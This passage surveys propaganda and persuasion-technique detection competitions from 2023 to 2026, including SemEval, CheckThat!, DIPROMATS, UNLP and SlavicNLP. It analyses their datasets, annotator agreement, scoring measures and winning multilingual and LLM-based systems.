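SemEval returned to news articles in 2023 with Task 3, which covered nine languages instead of one. Teams received training articles in English, French, German, Italian, Polish and Russian, and learned of the other three languages, Georgian, Greek and Spanish, only in the test phase. The organisers included Da San Martino and Nakov, who had helped create the Propaganda Techniques Corpus.

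The technique subtask was to identify which of 23 techniques appeared in each paragraph. A second subtask was to classify each article as opinion, reporting or satire. A third was to identify the article's frames, the angles from which it presented an issue, such as economics or morality.

### The articles and their labels

A year later, the organisers of another competition reused the whole collection. *Overview of the CLEF-2024 CheckThat! Lab Task 3 on Persuasion Techniques* (Piskorski, Stefanovitch and colleagues, 2024) reports 1,612 training articles with 37,493 labelled spans, and another 457 articles for development. The development articles are almost certainly the 2023 test set, because they include the three surprise languages. The table treats them as that test set, and the averages are calculated from the published totals.

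| Language | Training articles | Spans per article | Test articles | Spans per article |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 536 | 17 | 54 | 33 |
| French | 211 | 32 | 50 | 34 |
| German | 177 | 32 | 50 | 38 |
| Italian | 303 | 26 | 61 | 39 |
| Polish | 194 | 20 | 47 | 32 |
| Russian | 191 | 22 | 72 | 13 |
| Georgian | none | – | 29 | 8 |
| Greek | none | – | 64 | 11 |
| Spanish | none | – | 30 | 18 |

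The English training set appears to be the complete 2020 dataset. Both have 536 articles and nearly the same number of labels (9,002 against 8,981). The English test articles have about twice as many labels each as the training articles. They may be longer or more propagandistic, but the 2020 test articles also had more labels for their length than the training articles did. If the newer annotators applied more labels to similar text, English systems were again trained on sparser labels than they were tested on.

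### Twenty-three techniques in six categories

The new taxonomy has two levels. The table gives one technique from each category. The descriptions follow *A Corpus of Persuasion Techniques in Slavic Languages* (Piskorski, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2026), and the examples are adapted from those in the CheckThat! overview.

| Category | What the writer does | Techniques | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
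| Attack on reputation | Targets the people involved instead of the topic | 5 | Name calling: a headline about a "fascist" riot against vaccines |
| Justification | Supports a statement with an explanation or appeal | 5 | Appeal to authority: the Pope says it is true, so it belongs in the creed |
| Simplification | Leaves out causes, consequences or choices | 3 | Consequential oversimplification: one limit on free speech will end in a totalitarian state |
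| Distraction | Draws attention away from the main topic | 3 | Straw man: anyone who worries about the cost of free healthcare doesn't care if people die |
| Call | Urges readers to act or think in a certain way | 3 | Slogans: a short chant welcoming immigrants |
| Manipulative wording | Uses loaded, vague or exaggerated language | 4 | Exaggeration: people of some kind are present "at all levels, by the thousand" |

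The 2020 list of propaganda techniques had 14 entries, two of which combined more than one. The 2023 list splits these back into straw man, red herring, whataboutism, guilt by association (formerly reductio ad Hitlerum) and appeal to popularity (formerly bandwagon). It also restores obfuscation, which the 2020 organisers had dropped. It adds five new ones: appeal to hypocrisy, questioning the reputation, appeal to values, consequential oversimplification and appeal to time (the claim that the moment for action has come). A Slavic competition in 2025 added appeal to pity and false equivalence.

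The English training data probably contain few examples of the five added techniques, so a system would have to learn them mainly from the other languages. The number of labels rose by only 21. If annotators had searched the old articles again for these techniques, it should have risen by far more, unless many of the new labels replaced old ones. In the English articles that Piskorski and colleagues collected for 2024, the five techniques make up 23.5% of all labels, with questioning the reputation alone accounting for 15%.

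Separating the merged techniques gives analysts more precise labels, but some of these techniques are rare, which is why the 2020 organisers merged them. In the five test sets of 2024, red herring makes up at most 0.9% of the labels, and the Arabic set has no whataboutism.

### Why paragraphs are easier to score

Annotators still marked exact spans in 2023, but the competition's gold labels for a paragraph were the techniques that occurred in it. If an annotator marked "childish shouting" as loaded language and a system would have marked only "shouting", the paragraph gets the same label either way. The scorer can therefore compare two lists of technique names without a formula for partly overlapping spans.

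Paragraph labels also remove one source of disagreement between annotators. When Piskorski and colleagues looked at several articles, they found that annotators usually agreed on the technique but drew slightly different boundaries. In the 2019 corpus, by contrast, annotators usually disagreed because one had marked something that the other had not. Paragraph labels only partly help with this, because when an annotator misses a phrase, the paragraph keeps the label only if they marked the same technique elsewhere in it.

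However, the score contains less information, because a system gets the same credit for a paragraph with one insult as for one with six.

### How the winners handled nine languages

The Slovak team KInITVeraAI had the best score in six of the nine languages, including two of the three surprise languages. *KInITVeraAI at SemEval-2023 Task 3* (Hromádka, Smoleň et al., 2023) describes the single model the team used for all nine. It is the large version of XLM-RoBERTa, a relative of RoBERTa pre-trained on text in about a hundred languages. The team fine-tuned it on the combined data from the six languages that had training data.

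Joint training works because a multilingual model tends to represent sentences with similar meanings in similar ways, whatever their language. An Italian example of whataboutism can therefore help the model recognise one in Polish. This matters most for rare techniques, which may have only a few examples in any one language. The shared representation also lets the model label Georgian paragraphs without training on any labelled Georgian ones.

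The other main factor was the confidence threshold. For each paragraph, such a model estimates the probability of each of the 23 techniques, and the system reports those above the threshold. Hromádka and colleagues set separate thresholds for the training languages and the surprise languages. A model's probabilities may be systematically too low or too high in a language it was not trained on, so a threshold that suits German can be wrong for Greek. Threshold tuning had also raised scores by about five points in the 2019 competition, where the language stayed the same.

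*KInITVeraAI at SemEval-2023 Task 3* reports that its system reached a micro-F1 of 36 to 55 in the languages with training data and 26 to 45 in the surprise languages, which had none. The ranges overlap, so the system did not always score higher in a language with training data than in one without.

The missing training data may not account for the whole difference. The Georgian, Greek and Spanish test articles have between 8 and 18 spans each, while articles in five of the six training languages have more than 30. When techniques are sparse, a system has more chances to report one that isn't there, which lowers its precision. The Georgian test set also has only 218 spans across 23 techniques. Training the same system with and without a given language, then scoring both versions on the same articles, would be a fairer test of transfer.

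NAP, a team from the University of Stuttgart, won in French with the help of machine translation. *NAP at SemEval-2023 Task 3* (Falk, Eichel and Piccirilli, 2023) describes two ways the team used it to make extra training examples. Translating a labelled Italian paragraph into French gives a new French example, and translating a French paragraph into another language and back gives a paraphrase. In both cases, the new paragraph keeps the original labels.

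Translating labelled data is much easier with paragraph labels than it was for the Arabic span tasks, because there are no span boundaries to carry over. But a translation can still make a label wrong. For example, a paragraph labelled "name calling" no longer contains any if the translator turns the insult into a neutral noun. Falk and colleagues therefore had people evaluate the translated data, as well as measuring its quality automatically.

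### CheckThat! 2024 goes back to spans

In 2024 several of the same researchers ran a more difficult version at CheckThat!, a yearly set of fact-checking competitions at the European conference CLEF. Systems had to find each span and name its technique. The taxonomy was unchanged and the training data came from 2023, but the test articles were new and in Arabic, Bulgarian, English, Portuguese and Slovene. Of those five languages, only English had training data.

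For each of the four European languages, the organisers selected about 100 articles likely to contain many techniques. These covered subjects absent from the training articles, such as the war in Ukraine, climate change, COVID-19 and the Israeli–Palestinian conflict. The English articles came from 80 sources, whereas 13 outlets supplied most of the text in the Propaganda Techniques Corpus. The Arabic set had 1,642 paragraphs on a broader range of subjects.

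Two annotators marked each European article, and a separate curator reconciled their work. Before reconciliation, the annotators' agreement was low in all four languages. Krippendorff's alpha, the measure also used in the 2021 meme task, was 0.404 overall, below the recommended minimum of 0.667 cited by Piskorski and colleagues.

| Language | Alpha before curation | Gold spans | Spans per paragraph |
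|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.168 | 2,599 | 1.2 |
| Bulgarian | 0.197 | 1,732 | 1.9 |
| Slovene | 0.470 | 4,591 | 3.1 |
| Portuguese | 0.587 | 1,727 | 1.2 |

Surprisingly, English had the lowest alpha, although researchers had been labelling techniques in English news for five years. Small differences in span boundaries may have lowered alpha, depending on how strictly the organisers counted them, but that should affect every language. The figures don't cover Arabic, which had three annotators per paragraph, two curators and a different training procedure.

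### Comparing annotators who read different texts

Alpha measures agreement between people who labelled the same text. The Slovene and Portuguese teams didn't read each other's articles, so alpha can't show whether they meant the same thing by "casting doubt". The last column of the table shows that Slovene annotators marked more than twice as many spans per paragraph as Portuguese annotators, on mostly the same topics. The difference could come from the articles, since 80% of the Slovene ones were opinion pieces, or from Slovene annotators having a lower threshold for what counts as a technique.

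Nicolas Stefanovitch and Jakub Piskorski, two of the organisers, had published a method for this problem in 2023. It finds marked passages with similar meanings, even across articles and languages, and compares the labels that annotators gave them. If a Slovene annotator labels a phrase "casting doubt" and a Portuguese annotator labels a near-translation of it "questioning the reputation", the pair counts as a sign of inconsistency. Software can find such pairs because multilingual language models convert passages into lists of numbers, and passages with similar meanings get similar lists.

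The CheckThat! organisers used the method to group similar passages, then sent those with unusual labels back for review. Some of the conflicts came from individual annotators, and others from whole language teams that understood a definition differently or had different habits about span length. The organisers also used the method to calculate a coherence score for the European data before and after the review.

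| Labels included | Before review | After review |
|---|---|---|
| All techniques | 0.608 | 0.611 |
| Without loaded language and name calling | 0.279 | 0.284 |

Piskorski and colleagues consider the increase an improvement, mostly in consistency between languages, but it is very small. Either the review changed few labels or the score isn't sensitive to the changes it made.

The difference between the rows suggests that annotators used loaded language and name calling fairly consistently, and the other 21 techniques much less so. Chance doesn't explain the difference, because two labels drawn at random from the English test set match about 10% of the time with or without those two techniques. But the software can easily find true matches for loaded words and insults, which are often short and recur in many articles, while two accusations of hypocrisy may resemble each other only in subject.

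The method is also limited because similar wording can correctly have different labels. "They are all liars" is name calling when a columnist writes it as an opinion, but may not be a propaganda technique when a reporter quotes it. A low score can therefore come from differences in context as well as from careless labelling.

### A generous scoring rule

As slightly different boundaries would hardly matter to an analyst, the organisers gave more credit for near misses than the 2020 competition had. A prediction first has to name the right technique. It then earns full credit if it covers at least half of the gold span and is no more than twice as long. Beyond those limits the credit drops. For a gold span of 20 characters:

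| What the system marked | Credit |
|---|---|
| 10 of the 20 characters | 1.00 |
| 9 of the 20 characters | 0.45 |
| All 20 and 20 more | 1.00 |
| All 20 and 21 more | 0.49 |
| All 20 and 60 more | 0.25 |
| All 20 and 61 more | 0 |

One character can cost a system half of the credit, though across thousands of spans such cases should mostly even out.

The scorer pairs each prediction with at most one gold span, starting with the best match. This stops systems from raising precision by splitting a span they are confident about into pieces, which was possible under the earlier formula. But the printed procedure keeps pairing until it runs out of predictions or gold spans, even if the remaining ones have nothing in common. A wrong prediction then removes a gold span from the count of misses. If there are 20 gold spans and a system marks 10 phrases, 8 of them correctly, its F1 would normally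 be 0.53, but the printed procedure gives 0.57. The scoring program may work differently, but nothing in the published rule makes it unusually strict.

### Two teams and very low scores

Twenty-three teams registered and two submitted answers. UniBO entered all five languages and Mela entered only Arabic. After the competition, the organisers added their own version of XLM-RoBERTa, which they had trained on the 2023 data. The table gives micro-F1 and then macro-F1 on the 0-to-100 scale.

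| Language | Top team | Top team's scores | Organisers' system | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | UniBO | 9.2 / 6.1 | 7.8 / 8.6 | 0.9 / 0.1 |
| Bulgarian | UniBO | 11.4 / 8.1 | 13.2 / 12.8 | 0.9 / 0.2 |
| Portuguese | UniBO | 10.7 / 7.3 | 13.2 / 12.0 | 0.2 / not given |
| Slovene | UniBO | 12.3 / 7.5 | 15.3 / 12.7 | 0.3 / 0.2 |
| Arabic | Mela | 30.1 / 8.0 | 2.8 / 5.9 | 2.1 / 0.6 |

The baseline was the smaller version of XLM-RoBERTa, used in what the organisers call a zero-shot setting. It found almost nothing, so beating it is weak evidence that a system works well.

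UniBO translated training articles whose labels marked specific words, so it had to find where each label belonged in the translation. The Stuttgart team had avoided this problem because its labels applied to whole paragraphs. UniBO used a BERT-based model to match the translated words to the original ones, then moved the labels accordingly. One classifier picked out sentences likely to contain a technique, and 23 others, one per technique, marked the words. Using separate classifiers allows two techniques to overlap on the same phrase, but if the first classifier rejects a sentence, the system misses every technique in it.

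Mela scored a micro-F1 of 30.1 on the Arabic test and UniBO scored 10.8, but their macro-F1 scores were close, at 8.0 and 6.8. Loaded language makes up 61% of the Arabic labels, compared with 15% to 26% in the other languages. Mela, which used a multilingual version of BERT, was probably much better than UniBO at detecting that technique and not much better at the rest. The organisers' system had a macro-F1 about twice its micro-F1 in Arabic, so it presumably missed most of the loaded language. It was trained on European articles labelled by other teams, who may have used the label differently.

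Piskorski and colleagues conclude from the low scores that finding spans is harder than labelling paragraphs. The best evidence is their own system, which would have ranked between first and third in each of the six training languages on the 2023 paragraph test but never scored above 15.3 on spans in 2024. However, the articles, most of the languages and the annotators also changed between the two tests. To isolate the effect of spans, the organisers would also have had to score the 2024 predictions by paragraph.

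The English result suggests that the other changes mattered too. English was the only test language with training data, yet both systems had their lowest European scores there. In 2019, when the training and test articles came from the same collection, the best system for finding and naming techniques in English news scored 24.9 under a stricter scoring rule. By 2024 there were five more techniques to tell apart, the English test set included many new outlets, annotators rarely agreed, and some techniques were probably missing from the English training data. With so few entrants, the low scores could also partly reflect weak systems. The data don't show how much each factor contributed.

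### From techniques to narratives

SemEval-2025 Task 10 dropped techniques and asked what story an article told. It used articles about the war in Ukraine and climate change, in Bulgarian, English, Hindi, Portuguese and Russian, and had three subtasks:

- For each marked mention of a person, group or country, systems chose the role that the article gave it. The main roles were protagonist, antagonist and innocent, each with finer subdivisions.
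- For each article, systems picked the narratives it promoted from a fixed list for its topic. A narrative here is a recurring storyline, for example that the West is to blame for the war.
- Given an article and its main narrative, systems wrote a short explanation of how the text supported it.

The organisers presented the task as a way to study how online news builds and spreads manipulative narratives. Technique labels are poorly suited to that. An article that calls Ukraine's government "a criminal regime" and one that says the same of Russia's would both be labelled as name calling and loaded language, although they support opposite sides. Labels for roles and narratives distinguish the two articles. In 2024, CheckThat! had already included a task on heroes, villains and victims in memes.

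Roles and narratives also require more interpretation. Each topic needs its own list of narratives, so a system trained on storylines about Ukraine can't be applied to a dispute over vaccines without a new list and new labels, whereas name calling looks much the same in both. The 2023 technique data remained in use, including in public tools for analysing news, and the CheckThat! organisers planned to extend technique detection from news to texts such as parliamentary debates.

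## Diplomats, parliaments and Telegram, 2023 to 2026

From 2023, several competitions moved technique detection from news articles to texts by officials, politicians and social media channels. One practical advantage is that these texts usually have a single speaker, whereas news articles mix the journalist's words with quotations.

### Diplomats' tweets

DIPROMATS ran in 2023 and 2024 at IberLEF, a yearly set of competitions on Spanish and other Iberian languages. *Overview of DIPROMATS 2023*, by Moral, Marco and colleagues, describes 12,012 English and 9,591 Spanish tweets by governments, embassies, ambassadors and other authorities of China, Russia, the United States and the European Union. The tweets date from January 2020 to March 2021, a period that covers the first year of the COVID-19 pandemic. The organisers trained systems on the older tweets and tested them on the newer ones, which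 is closer than a random split to how people would use a detector.

They adapted the 2019 list of techniques to diplomacy, dropping some and adding others from books on political communication.

| Group | Techniques |
|---|---|
| Appeal to commonality | Flag-waving; appeal to a community's will, tradition or history |
| Discrediting the opponent | Name calling; undiplomatic assertiveness or whataboutism; scapegoating; propaganda slinging (accusing others of propaganda or lies); personal attacks; appeal to fear; absurdity appeal (calling an opponent ridiculous); demonisation; doubt; reductio ad Hitlerum |
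| Loaded language | Loaded language |
| Appeal to authority | Appeal to false authority; bandwagoning |

Some of these labels cover fairly ordinary diplomacy. The example given for bandwagoning is a tweet that praises Germany for acting against Hezbollah and asks other EU members to do the same. An accusation of lying counts as propaganda slinging whether or not it is true.

Only 23.4% of the English tweets and 19.6% of the Spanish ones contained a propaganda technique. Personal attacks and reductio ad Hitlerum had no training examples.

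Agreement between the two main annotators was high by the standards of this field. Their kappa for techniques was 0.56 on a first sample of 100 tweets and 0.80 on a new sample of 231, after they discussed their disagreements and revised the criteria. The second figure covers only the six techniques that appeared more than once, so leaving out the rare ones may explain part of the rise. Labelling whole tweets, like labelling paragraphs, also avoided disputes over span boundaries.

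### A measure that makes every system look good

The official measure was ICM, which comes from information theory. A rare label carries more information than a common one, so a system scores higher for correctly identifying a rare technique. Labels in the same group share some of their information, so mistaking name calling for doubt is penalized less than mistaking it for flag-waving. Raw ICM has no fixed minimum or maximum, so Moral and colleagues rescaled it to give the gold labels a score of 100 and a program that assigns every tweet the rarest label a score of 0 (they print these as 1 and 0).

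The table gives the best team's ICM for each task, followed by its macro-F1. The last two columns give the same two scores for a program that always outputs "no propaganda" and for the organisers' fine-tuned RoBERTa.

| Job | Winner | Winner's scores | Always "no propaganda" | Organisers' RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, yes or no | Mario | 82.0 / 80.9 | 64.6 / 46.0 | 80.7 / 79.4 |
| English, four groups | NL4IA | 93.9 / 55.9 | 88.7 / 18.4 | 93.3 / 53.4 |
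| English, 15 techniques | NL4IA | 92.5 / 48.4 | 86.4 / 7.7 | 91.8 / 34.2 |
| Spanish, yes or no | PropaLTL | 84.2 / 80.9 | 68.5 / 45.3 | 84.5 / 81.2 |
| Spanish, four groups | UniLeon-UniBO | 91.2 / 43.0 | 85.9 / 18.1 | 91.7 / 47.1 |
| Spanish, 15 techniques | UniLeon-UniBO | 90.4 / 27.9 | 86.0 / 7.0 | 90.5 / 31.1 |

ICM makes systems look better at naming 15 techniques than at answering yes or no. A program that never detects anything scores 86.4 on the English naming task, because giving every tweet the rarest label scores so badly that almost anything else lands near the top of the scale. NL4IA covered about 45% of the distance from that program to a perfect score, and Mario covered about 49% on the yes-or-no task. Moral and colleagues acknowledge that their rescaled ICM separated systems less well than F1 did.

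They also write that two or three teams typically beat their RoBERTa model. That is roughly true in English, where two to four teams did, but in Spanish no team beat it on any of the three tasks. The choice of measure also affected the Spanish ranking. On the 15 techniques, ELiRF-VRAIN ranked below UniLeon-UniBO despite having a higher macro-F1 (36.3 against 27.9).

Several leading teams, including NL4IA and UniLeon-UniBO, added the author's country to the text of each tweet. The rules allowed this, but it raises a problem that outlet labels also had. If one country's officials use more propaganda techniques in the training data, a system can learn to associate that country with propaganda, and it may then classify the same sentence differently depending on the sender's country. The overview gives no scores for the same systems without the country, so the size of this effect is unknown.

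### The same tweets again in 2024

The second edition reused the tweets but cut the list to seven techniques in three groups. According to DIPROMATS, this was meant to balance the distribution better. The organisers kept the test data private to prevent overfitting in later experiments (DIPROMATS, *Task 1 Data*).

Victor Vectors won the yes-or-no task, and DSHacker won the task of assigning tweets to groups. *VICTOR VECTORS @ DIPROMATS 2024* (2024) describes how the team balanced the classes by having a large language model paraphrase some training tweets. DSHacker also has the top score for techniques in ODESIA's *DIPROMATS 2024*, a set of leaderboards hosted by the organisers' university. The best rescaled ICM scores there are 66.1 for the yes-or-no task, 52.2 for groups and 48.0 for techniques.

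In 2023 the best scores were between 82 and 94, on the same tweets and with more techniques to distinguish. Systems almost certainly didn't get that much worse. UMUteam took a similar approach in both years, and *UMUTEAM at DIPROMATS 2024*, by García-Díaz, Pan and colleagues, reports that its macro-F1 on the yes-or-no task rose from 76.8 to 81.2 in English and fell from 78.9 to 78.1 in Spanish. Over the same period, the team's published ICM fell from about 80 to 65.8, the figure ODESIA gives. Most likely, ICM was rescaled differently.

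The 2024 edition also had a task on narratives, in which systems received a description of each storyline and two or three example tweets. Only two teams entered. García-Díaz and colleagues prompted two small language models, Zephyr and Tulu. The organisers' baseline was a larger model, Mixtral 8x7B. Zephyr's average F1 was 42.1 in English, just above the baseline's 41.6, and 37.4 in Spanish, well below the baseline's 45.2.

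### Ukrainian Telegram, 2025

In 2025, the Ukrainian workshop UNLP ran a competition on detecting manipulation in 9,557 posts from news and political channels on Telegram. *The UNLP 2025 Shared Task on Detecting Social Media Manipulation* (Kyslyi, Romanyshyn and Sydorskyi, 2025) reports that 55% of the posts were in Ukrainian and the rest in Russian. Media experts labelled the posts for Texty.org.ua, a Ukrainian media organisation.

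| Label | Posts |
|---|---|
| Loaded language | 4,932 |
| Cherry picking | 1,280 |
| Glittering generalities | 1,206 |
| Cliché | 1,158 |
| Euphoria | 1,157 |
| Fear, uncertainty and doubt | 961 |
| Appeal to fear | 750 |
| Whataboutism | 393 |
| Bandwagon | 393 |
| Straw man | 345 |

Texty.org.ua based the list on Ukrainian research into Russian propaganda and on a focus group of journalists, editors and media analysts. The group also considered which manipulations might be acceptable during the active phase of the war. The question is reasonable for a country under attack, but it brings a message's purpose into a list meant to describe its rhetoric.

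Cherry picking, the second most common label, is close to card stacking, which the 2019 corpus left out. Media experts who follow the war may well notice what a post omits, but a system given only the post would need the same background knowledge to do so.

The competition had two subtasks. One was to name the techniques in each post, scored by macro-F1. The other was to find the manipulative passages without naming the technique, scored by an F1 based on the overlap between the system's spans and the gold spans. Of the 51 teams that registered, 22 submitted answers.

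| Team | Naming techniques | Finding spans |
|---|---|---|
| GA | 49.4 | 64.1 |
| MolodiAmbitni | 47.0 | 60.0 |
| CVisBetter_SEU | 45.5 | 60.5 |

Judging by the label counts, a program that gave every post all ten labels would score about 21 on the naming subtask. The leading systems scored well above this trivial baseline, but they still mislabeled or missed a large share of the techniques.

GA won both subtasks with Gemma 2 27B, an open language model from Google. For naming techniques, the team fine-tuned the model, set a separate confidence threshold for each technique and averaged several versions trained on different parts of the data. Finding spans needed a bigger change because Gemma processes text from left to right. Its representation of a word doesn't reflect the words after it, but whether a word is manipulative often depends on the rest of the sentence. Bazdyrev, Bashtovyi and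 colleagues, in *Transforming Causal LLM into MLM Encoder for Detecting Social Media Manipulation*, removed this restriction and trained the model to fill in hidden words in Ukrainian and Russian news. They then fine-tuned it to mark each character as manipulative or not.

CVisBetter_SEU used XLM-RoBERTa, as the 2023 winner had. GA's model was roughly fifty times larger but scored only about four points higher on each subtask.

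MolodiAmbitni classified techniques with a smaller Gemma model and found spans with XLM-RoBERTa. Akhynko, Kosovan and Trokhymovych (2025) report in *Hidden Persuasion* that training XLM-RoBERTa to classify techniques while marking spans raised its span score from 58.6 to 59.9. Hitachi had used the same idea in 2020. MolodiAmbitni's technique classifier predicted loaded language accurately but did poorly on whataboutism and straw man.

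The public leaderboard predicted the final ranking almost perfectly, with public and final scores correlating above 0.99 on both subtasks. In 2020, by contrast, the two leaders on the development set finished 18th and 25th. Kyslyi and colleagues attribute the high correlation to dividing the posts so that each part had the same mix of techniques. But posts from one channel could end up in both the training and the test data, so the team recommends separating channels and time periods in future. The correlation shows that the public and final test sets were alike, but it is weak evidence of how the systems would do on channels absent from the training data.

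### Parliamentary debates in Slavic languages, 2025

A competition at the Slavic NLP workshop in the same year was, as far as its organisers knew, the first on techniques in parliamentary debates. In *SlavicNLP 2025 Shared Task*, Piskorski, Dimitrov and colleagues (2025) describe test texts from the Bulgarian, Croatian, Polish and Slovene parliaments, together with Russian texts, mostly about the war in Ukraine and migration. They call the Russian texts social media posts in one place and news articles in another, while a later paper on the same material calls them Telegram posts.

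The list of techniques grew from 23 to 25.

| Category | Techniques |
|---|---|
| Attack on reputation | Name calling; guilt by association; casting doubt; appeal to hypocrisy; questioning the reputation |
| Justification | Flag-waving; appeal to authority; appeal to popularity; appeal to fear or prejudice; appeal to values |
| Simplification | Causal oversimplification; false dilemma; consequential oversimplification; false equivalence (new) |
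| Distraction | Straw man; whataboutism; red herring; appeal to pity (new) |
| Call | Slogans; conversation killer; appeal to time |
| Manipulative wording | Loaded language; obfuscation; exaggeration or minimisation; repetition |

With this many techniques, some are hard to tell apart. Casting doubt is supposed to question someone's competence or credibility, while questioning the reputation is supposed to attack their moral character. But the guidelines illustrate the second with a Polish speaker who tells rival parties that they governed for 20 years and failed to prepare the country for war, which sounds at least as much like an attack on their competence. Both techniques are common in the debates, so a system that confuses them could lose many points.

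Teams could train on data from the earlier SemEval and CheckThat! competitions and on 77 new documents, none of them Croatian. In the first subtask, systems decided whether a paragraph contained any technique. In the second, they named the techniques. Eight teams submitted valid answers. The table gives the best score in each language, often from different teams. The figures for spans per paragraph and for always answering "yes" are calculated from the published counts.

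| Language | Test paragraphs | Spans per paragraph | Yes or no, best F1 | Always "yes" | Naming, best micro-F1 | Naming, best macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Croatian | 74 | 3.6 | 96 | 63 | 49 | 36 |
| Polish | 729 | 3.0 | 90 | 78 | 42 | 32 |
| Bulgarian | 1,361 | 1.9 | 88 | 70 | 41 | 32 |
| Slovene | 487 | 1.1 | 86 | 49 | 32 | 26 |
| Russian | 590 | 1.4 | 87 | 86 | 30 | 21 |

Piskorski and colleagues conclude that yes-or-no detection is relatively simple, with scores around 90, but this is misleading for Russian, where three-quarters of the paragraphs contain a technique. Answering "yes" every time in Russian scores 86, and four of the seven teams did worse. The Slovene result is much better evidence of skill, because only a third of the paragraphs contain a technique and the best system still reached 86.

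The organisers' baseline, a fine-tuned XLM-RoBERTa, matched or came within two points of the best team in every language except Russian. They interpret this as the upper limit of current technology. A simpler explanation is that most teams had fine-tuned similar models on similar data. Inconsistent labels could also limit scores, but the organisers published no figures on annotator agreement to help judge this.

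FactUE, which scored best or tied for best in three languages, used GPT-4 to rewrite training texts in a neutral style while keeping their meaning. The team then trained its model to tell the originals from the rewrites, so that it would learn the persuasive wording and not the topic.

PSAL_NLP was the most successful team at naming techniques, with the highest macro-F1 in four languages and the highest micro-F1 in two. Jose and Greenstadt (2025) describe its system in *LLMs for Detection and Classification of Persuasion Techniques in Slavic Parliamentary Debates*. Without any training, the team prompted two OpenAI models, GPT-4o mini and o4-mini, to reason step by step and quote the words that contained each technique. It split the 25 definitions between two prompts so that the models had fewer to handle at once. The team came last or nearly last on the yes-or-no subtask. Prompting may suit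 rare techniques because it relies on definitions rather than the examples that fine-tuning needs.

Differences between the languages are hard to interpret. Piskorski and colleagues attribute the low Russian scores to genre, arguing that systems could not transfer what they learned from parliamentary debates. But the Russian texts also differ in language, have different annotators and are about a third as long. There are no Russian debates or Bulgarian social media posts to compare them with. Croatian had the highest naming scores despite having no training data, but only 34 paragraphs in its test set contain any technique, so luck may have played a part. Scores also tend to be higher where paragraphs contain more spans, presumably because a guess at a common technique is then more likely to be right.

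### The 2026 Slavic corpus

In July 2026 Piskorski and colleagues released a corpus of 222 documents in Bulgarian, Polish and Russian, with 7,412 labelled spans. The document count in each language equals the combined training and test documents of the 2025 competition, so the corpus is the competition's material for three of its five languages, with sentence-level labels added. Because the corpus is now public, nobody can use those texts as a hidden test again.

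| | Bulgarian | Polish | Russian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | 79 | 53 | 90 |
| Labelled spans | 3,275 | 3,048 | 1,089 |
| Spans per 1,000 words | 36 | 47 | 34 |
| Sentences with a technique | 50% | 46% | 59% |

The English news articles in the 2020 test had 27 labels per 1,000 words. Politicians arguing about abortion or military aid may use more persuasion techniques than partisan websites do, although the longer list of techniques and different annotators would also raise the count.

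Piskorski and colleagues describe which techniques their annotators found hardest to detect:

- Whataboutism and red herrings are difficult because in a long debate a change of subject can seem relevant.
- To notice a straw man, a reader has to remember what the opponent said earlier.
- False equivalence looks like fairness unless the reader knows the issue well.
- Causal and consequential oversimplification require the reader to think of causes or outcomes that the speaker left out.
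- Obfuscation has to be recognised from a lack of clear meaning, with no particular word to point to.

Most of these techniques depend on something outside the marked phrase, but Piskorski and colleagues gave the system only a span or a single sentence in each of their three experiments on the corpus. The table gives the macro-F1 scores.

| System | Input | Labels | Bulgarian | Polish | Russian |
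|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple classifier | Marked span | 25 techniques | 19 | 18 | 4 |
| Fine-tuned models | Sentence | 25 techniques | 24 | 23 | 7 |
| Five prompted models | Sentence | 6 categories | 25–29 | 24–29 | 20–23 |

The simple classifier was a support vector machine, an older method that needs little computing, and it used sequences of three to five characters. It did fairly well on techniques recognisable from their wording, with an F1 of 60 for loaded language in Bulgarian and 68 in Polish, and 59 for repetition in both. For straw man, its F1 was 6 in Bulgarian and 0 in Polish and Russian. Across all techniques, its micro-F1 was 34 in Bulgarian, 35 in Polish and 11 in Russian. Answering "loaded language" every time, which requires no learning, would have scored at least 20 in Russian.

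The fine-tuned models were all variants of BERT. The team used XLM-RoBERTa for Bulgarian, and models pre-trained on Polish and Russian for those languages. They recognised some techniques well, such as name calling in Bulgarian (68) and appeals to values and to authority in Polish (61 each). The Russian model had about 1,100 training sentences, while the others had about 3,000 each, and it found very little even after the team added the validation data to its training.

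The models sometimes detected techniques that people found hard to identify. The scores were 40 for red herring in both Bulgarian and Polish, and 42 for consequential oversimplification in Bulgarian. These scores are based on between 7 and 15 test examples, so they could easily be luck.

In the third experiment, the team used zero-shot prompts to test how well GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B could identify which of the six broad categories a sentence contained. Micro-F1 ranged from 25 to 40, and Gemma 3 scored highest in Bulgarian and Polish. When the team asked a separate yes-or-no question about each category, the models scored up to 56 for attacks on reputation and up to 50 for manipulative wording, but never above 28 for distraction.

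These models, which Piskorski and colleagues call state of the art, were small or cheap when they came out in 2024 and early 2025, and were far behind the best by July 2026. The results are therefore a poor guide to what a current model could do, though they are a fair baseline for the corpus.

The instructions and the amount of context may also have lowered their scores. In 2025, PSAL_NLP had used GPT-4o mini and another small model to reach a macro-F1 of 32 in Bulgarian and Polish, on 25 techniques instead of six categories. Its systems worked on whole paragraphs from the same collection of debates. Paragraphs contain more techniques than sentences, which makes correct guesses more likely, but they also include more of the argument.

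### The 2026 competition programme

None of the main series seems to have run a competition on the lists of propaganda techniques in 2026. SemEval, which had hosted four such competitions between 2020 and 2024, turned to related problems. Its 2026 tasks included detecting polarisation in online posts, detecting evasive answers by politicians in interviews, and finding the phrases that mark a text as a conspiracy theory.

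CheckThat! returned to fact-checking, and Touché, a series on argumentation, came closest to propaganda detection with a task on fallacies. Straw man, red herring and false dilemma are also on the lists of persuasion techniques, but loaded language and name calling, which make up much of the earlier datasets, are not errors of reasoning in the same sense.

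## Large language models on the same tests, 2023 to 2026

From 2023, researchers used the competition datasets to test large language models such as GPT-4. Most competition entrants had fine-tuned a model on thousands of labelled examples. A large language model can attempt the task from written instructions alone (zero-shot prompting), or from instructions and a few labelled examples (few-shot prompting). If prompting worked as well as fine-tuning, people could build a detector for a new language without paying annotators to label training data.

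The first results for GPT-4 differed widely, but they came from different tasks. *Large Language Models for Propaganda Detection* (Sprenkamp, Jones and Zavolokina, 2023) reported that GPT-4 scored 58 on the 0-to-100 scale, close to a fine-tuned model's 63. *Are Large Language Models Good at Detecting Propaganda?* (Jose and Greenstadt, 2025) reported 16 for GPT-4 and 67 for a fine-tuned model. The fine-tuned models in both papers had probably done neither of GPT-4's tasks.

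### Listing the techniques in an article

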